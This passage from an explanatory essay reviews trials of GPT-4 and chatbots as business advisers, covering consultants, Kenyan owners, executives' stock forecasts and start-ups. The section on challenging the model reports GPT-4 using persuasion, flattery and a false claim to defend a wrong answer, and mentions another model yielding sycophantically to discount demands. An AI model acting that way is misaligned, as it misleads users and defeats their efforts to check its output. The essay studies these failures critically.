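In the BCG shoe tasks, the consultants who started out weaker gained the most from GPT-4, while in Kenya the weaker business owners did worse. Otis and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Kenyan owners had more choices to make. A consultant drafting a press release can use most of what the model writes, but a Kenyan owner received about two dozen suggestions on average, could act on only a few, and had to judge which ones fitted the business.

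Choosing good advice takes knowledge that a struggling owner may lack. A baker in their first year, for example, might not know roughly how many customers a discount would bring in, as an experienced baker would. The people with the most to gain from an adviser may therefore be the least able to filter its advice. Weaker businesses may also have had less cash to absorb a failed experiment, but the trial didn't separate this effect from that of poor judgement.

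### Challenging the model in the chat

The usual safeguard against these failures is to have a person check the output. The simplest check is to question the model, but a study of the BCG brand case suggests that this can backfire.

Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues examined the logs of consultants who used GPT-4 on the case. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that they studied 72 consultants who tried to validate its answers and recorded 4,339 prompts. The researchers sorted GPT-4's replies by persuasive technique, using the classical appeals to credibility, logic and emotion.

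When consultants challenged a recommendation, GPT-4 often defended it at greater length. At first it added supporting statistics and comparisons. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised transparency, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of arguments. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then told the consultant that they hadn't provided any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* also reports that GPT-4 sometimes produced a lot of unrequested analysis, which could lead consultants to override their own judgement.

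The number of people in the study is unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives it as 244, which matches the number of people in the two groups that had GPT-4 in the brand case. If 72 people had written all 4,339 prompts, they would have averaged 60 each in about half an hour. The prompts therefore probably came from all 244 people, of whom 72 tried to check the answer. If so, about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4 in a way that the researchers counted as checking.

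The study provides stronger evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of what effect it had. The researchers didn't randomly assign consultants to challenge the model or not, so the logs can't show whether arguing with GPT-4 made them more likely to choose the wrong brand. Some of the categories are also broad. The study counts an apology followed by a calculation as persuasion, but a model would also respond that way if it had checked its work and found it sound. Because the case was built around an error, the study includes few occasions when GPT-4 was right to defend its answer. All the logs come from one task and one model from 2023.

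Other models have had the opposite fault of agreeing too readily, as Claudius did when customers pressed it for discounts. Users can learn little about whether an answer is right by asking "Are you sure?", because a model can defend a mistake or abandon a correct answer.

Walsh reports that the researchers recommend that people check facts outside the chat and ask for neutral, academic answers instead of confident ones, and that companies have separate models criticise the output. The BCG experiment included none of these remedies. The case for checking outside the chat is clearest, because the interview notes contained the evidence that GPT-4 had missed, and nothing argued in the chat could change them.

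### Making reviewers slow down

A reviewer who trusts a language model may not check its output, so some researchers have tried to make checking harder to skip. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment that added friction to the review of model-generated text. This improved accuracy without significantly increasing the time people took.

That is encouraging because lack of time is the usual excuse for skipping a review. A form that can't be submitted until the reviewer enters the page of the interview notes supporting a recommendation would add friction that a written rule, like the ones the consultancies had, does not. The bakery's owner could do something similar by writing the source of each figure next to it before acting on a plan. Nobody has tested these particular versions.

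### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

A 2025 experiment compared consulting a chatbot with another common check, asking colleagues. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of Nvidia, which makes computer chips for AI. As Çelebi (2025) describes in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, participants saw a recent price chart and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with peers while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone made a second forecast.

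Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic, more overconfident and less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

The evidence for the shift towards optimism is more convincing than the evidence for the loss of accuracy. The experiment used only Nvidia, so accuracy depended heavily on how one share price happened to move. If the price had jumped, the more optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate. Nvidia is also an unusual share to forecast because it had risen sharply in the preceding years.

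Separate research on language models supports the result about optimism. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked models to forecast short-term returns from past returns and price charts. The models predicted that recent trends would continue, although returns on individual shares tend to reverse. Their forecasts were too optimistic overall, and their confidence intervals were too narrow. An executive who showed ChatGPT a rising chart could easily have received a confident forecast of a further rise.

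The result may not apply to all forecasting. Models outperformed managers in the Kickstarter study, where the task was to pick which of two projects would do better, not to predict how far a trend would go. For an owner, the Nvidia experiment is most relevant to questions like "Sales have risen for six months, so how many staff will I need by spring?" It also suggests that writing down a private estimate first may not be enough, because the executives had all done that and ChatGPT still influenced their forecasts.

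### Trials in which AI helped

Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite other research in which AI brings larger gains when people create content than when they make decisions. Their own trial fits that pattern, as does a study they discuss in which less skilled customer support workers became more productive. Much of a business's work involves creating content, such as drafting a price list or replying to a complaint. An owner can expect a chatbot to help with these tasks, and the results about strategy don't contradict that.

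*Mapping AI into Production* (2026), a trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups, provides more recent evidence that AI can improve a company's results. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, who also worked on the Kenyan study, showed some of the start-ups how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, these start-ups then found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times as much revenue.

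That is a far better outcome than the near-zero average in Kenya, but the two trials tested different things. The start-ups received information about where AI had worked for other firms, then decided for themselves how to use it. They didn't receive a model's advice about what to sell or charge. The start-up trial suggests that businesses can gain a lot from knowing which jobs to give a model. The BCG consultants found that choice difficult, since the brand case looked no harder than the tasks GPT-4 did well.

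### How much newer models change

A 2026 model might well solve the BCG brand case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that any task can become feasible when a new model comes out, and today's models are much better than earlier ones at combining a spreadsheet with a set of notes. They still struggle with longer work such as Epoch AI's research tasks, which require them to pick out the key findings, a harder version of noticing the decisive remark in an interview.

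If models make fewer mistakes, people can lean on them too heavily and still come out ahead on average. Let w be the share of questions that the model gets wrong, G the percentage points that it adds to people's accuracy when it is right, and L the points that it costs them when it is wrong. The average change in accuracy is

(1 − w) × G − w × L

In the brand case, GPT-4's wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 14 points (L) for consultants without training. The trial had no matching case that GPT-4 got right, so the gain from a right answer (G) is unknown. If G were 10 points, GPT-4 would raise average accuracy as long as it was wrong on fewer than 10/(10 + 14), or about 42%, of such questions. A newer model that was wrong on 5% of them would raise average accuracy by 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 14 = 8.8 points.

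Better models may also make people check less, which increases L. In the worst case, everyone would follow the model's wrong answer and L would rise to 84.5, the accuracy of consultants working alone. The average gain would still be 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 84.5 = 5.3 points.

This calculation treats all errors alike, but some cost a business much more than others. In the worst case, AI adds 9.5 correct answers per 100 questions and takes away 4.2. If each lost answer costs the business more than about 2.3 times what each added one earns, using AI without checking its answers loses money overall. An error in a decision such as a five-year lease could easily cost that much more, so checking remains worthwhile even with a very good model. Checking the wording of an advertisement may not be worth the time.

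Most of the assistant's suggestions in Kenya were reasonable ideas for some business, but the weaker owners needed help choosing among them, which a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily provide. The researchers propose giving the assistant an owner's accounts and details of local competition so that it can leave out advice that doesn't fit. They also suggest checklists and warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins. A newer model could tailor its advice further by prompting the owner for the cost of the milk before suggesting a discount. These proposals are plausible, but the trial didn't test them.

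Nobody seems to have repeated either trial with a current model. Researchers have retested the models many times, on tax returns, legal questions and simulated shops, but those tests leave out the person who decides what to do with the answer. An exact repeat of the Kenyan trial would be difficult in 2026 because many more people in the comparison group would probably already ask a chatbot for advice. Even in 2023, 36% of the trial's participants used ChatGPT at least once a week. A new trial could instead give every owner an assistant and vary only how it works, for example by having half of the assistants ask about costs and spare capacity before suggesting anything.
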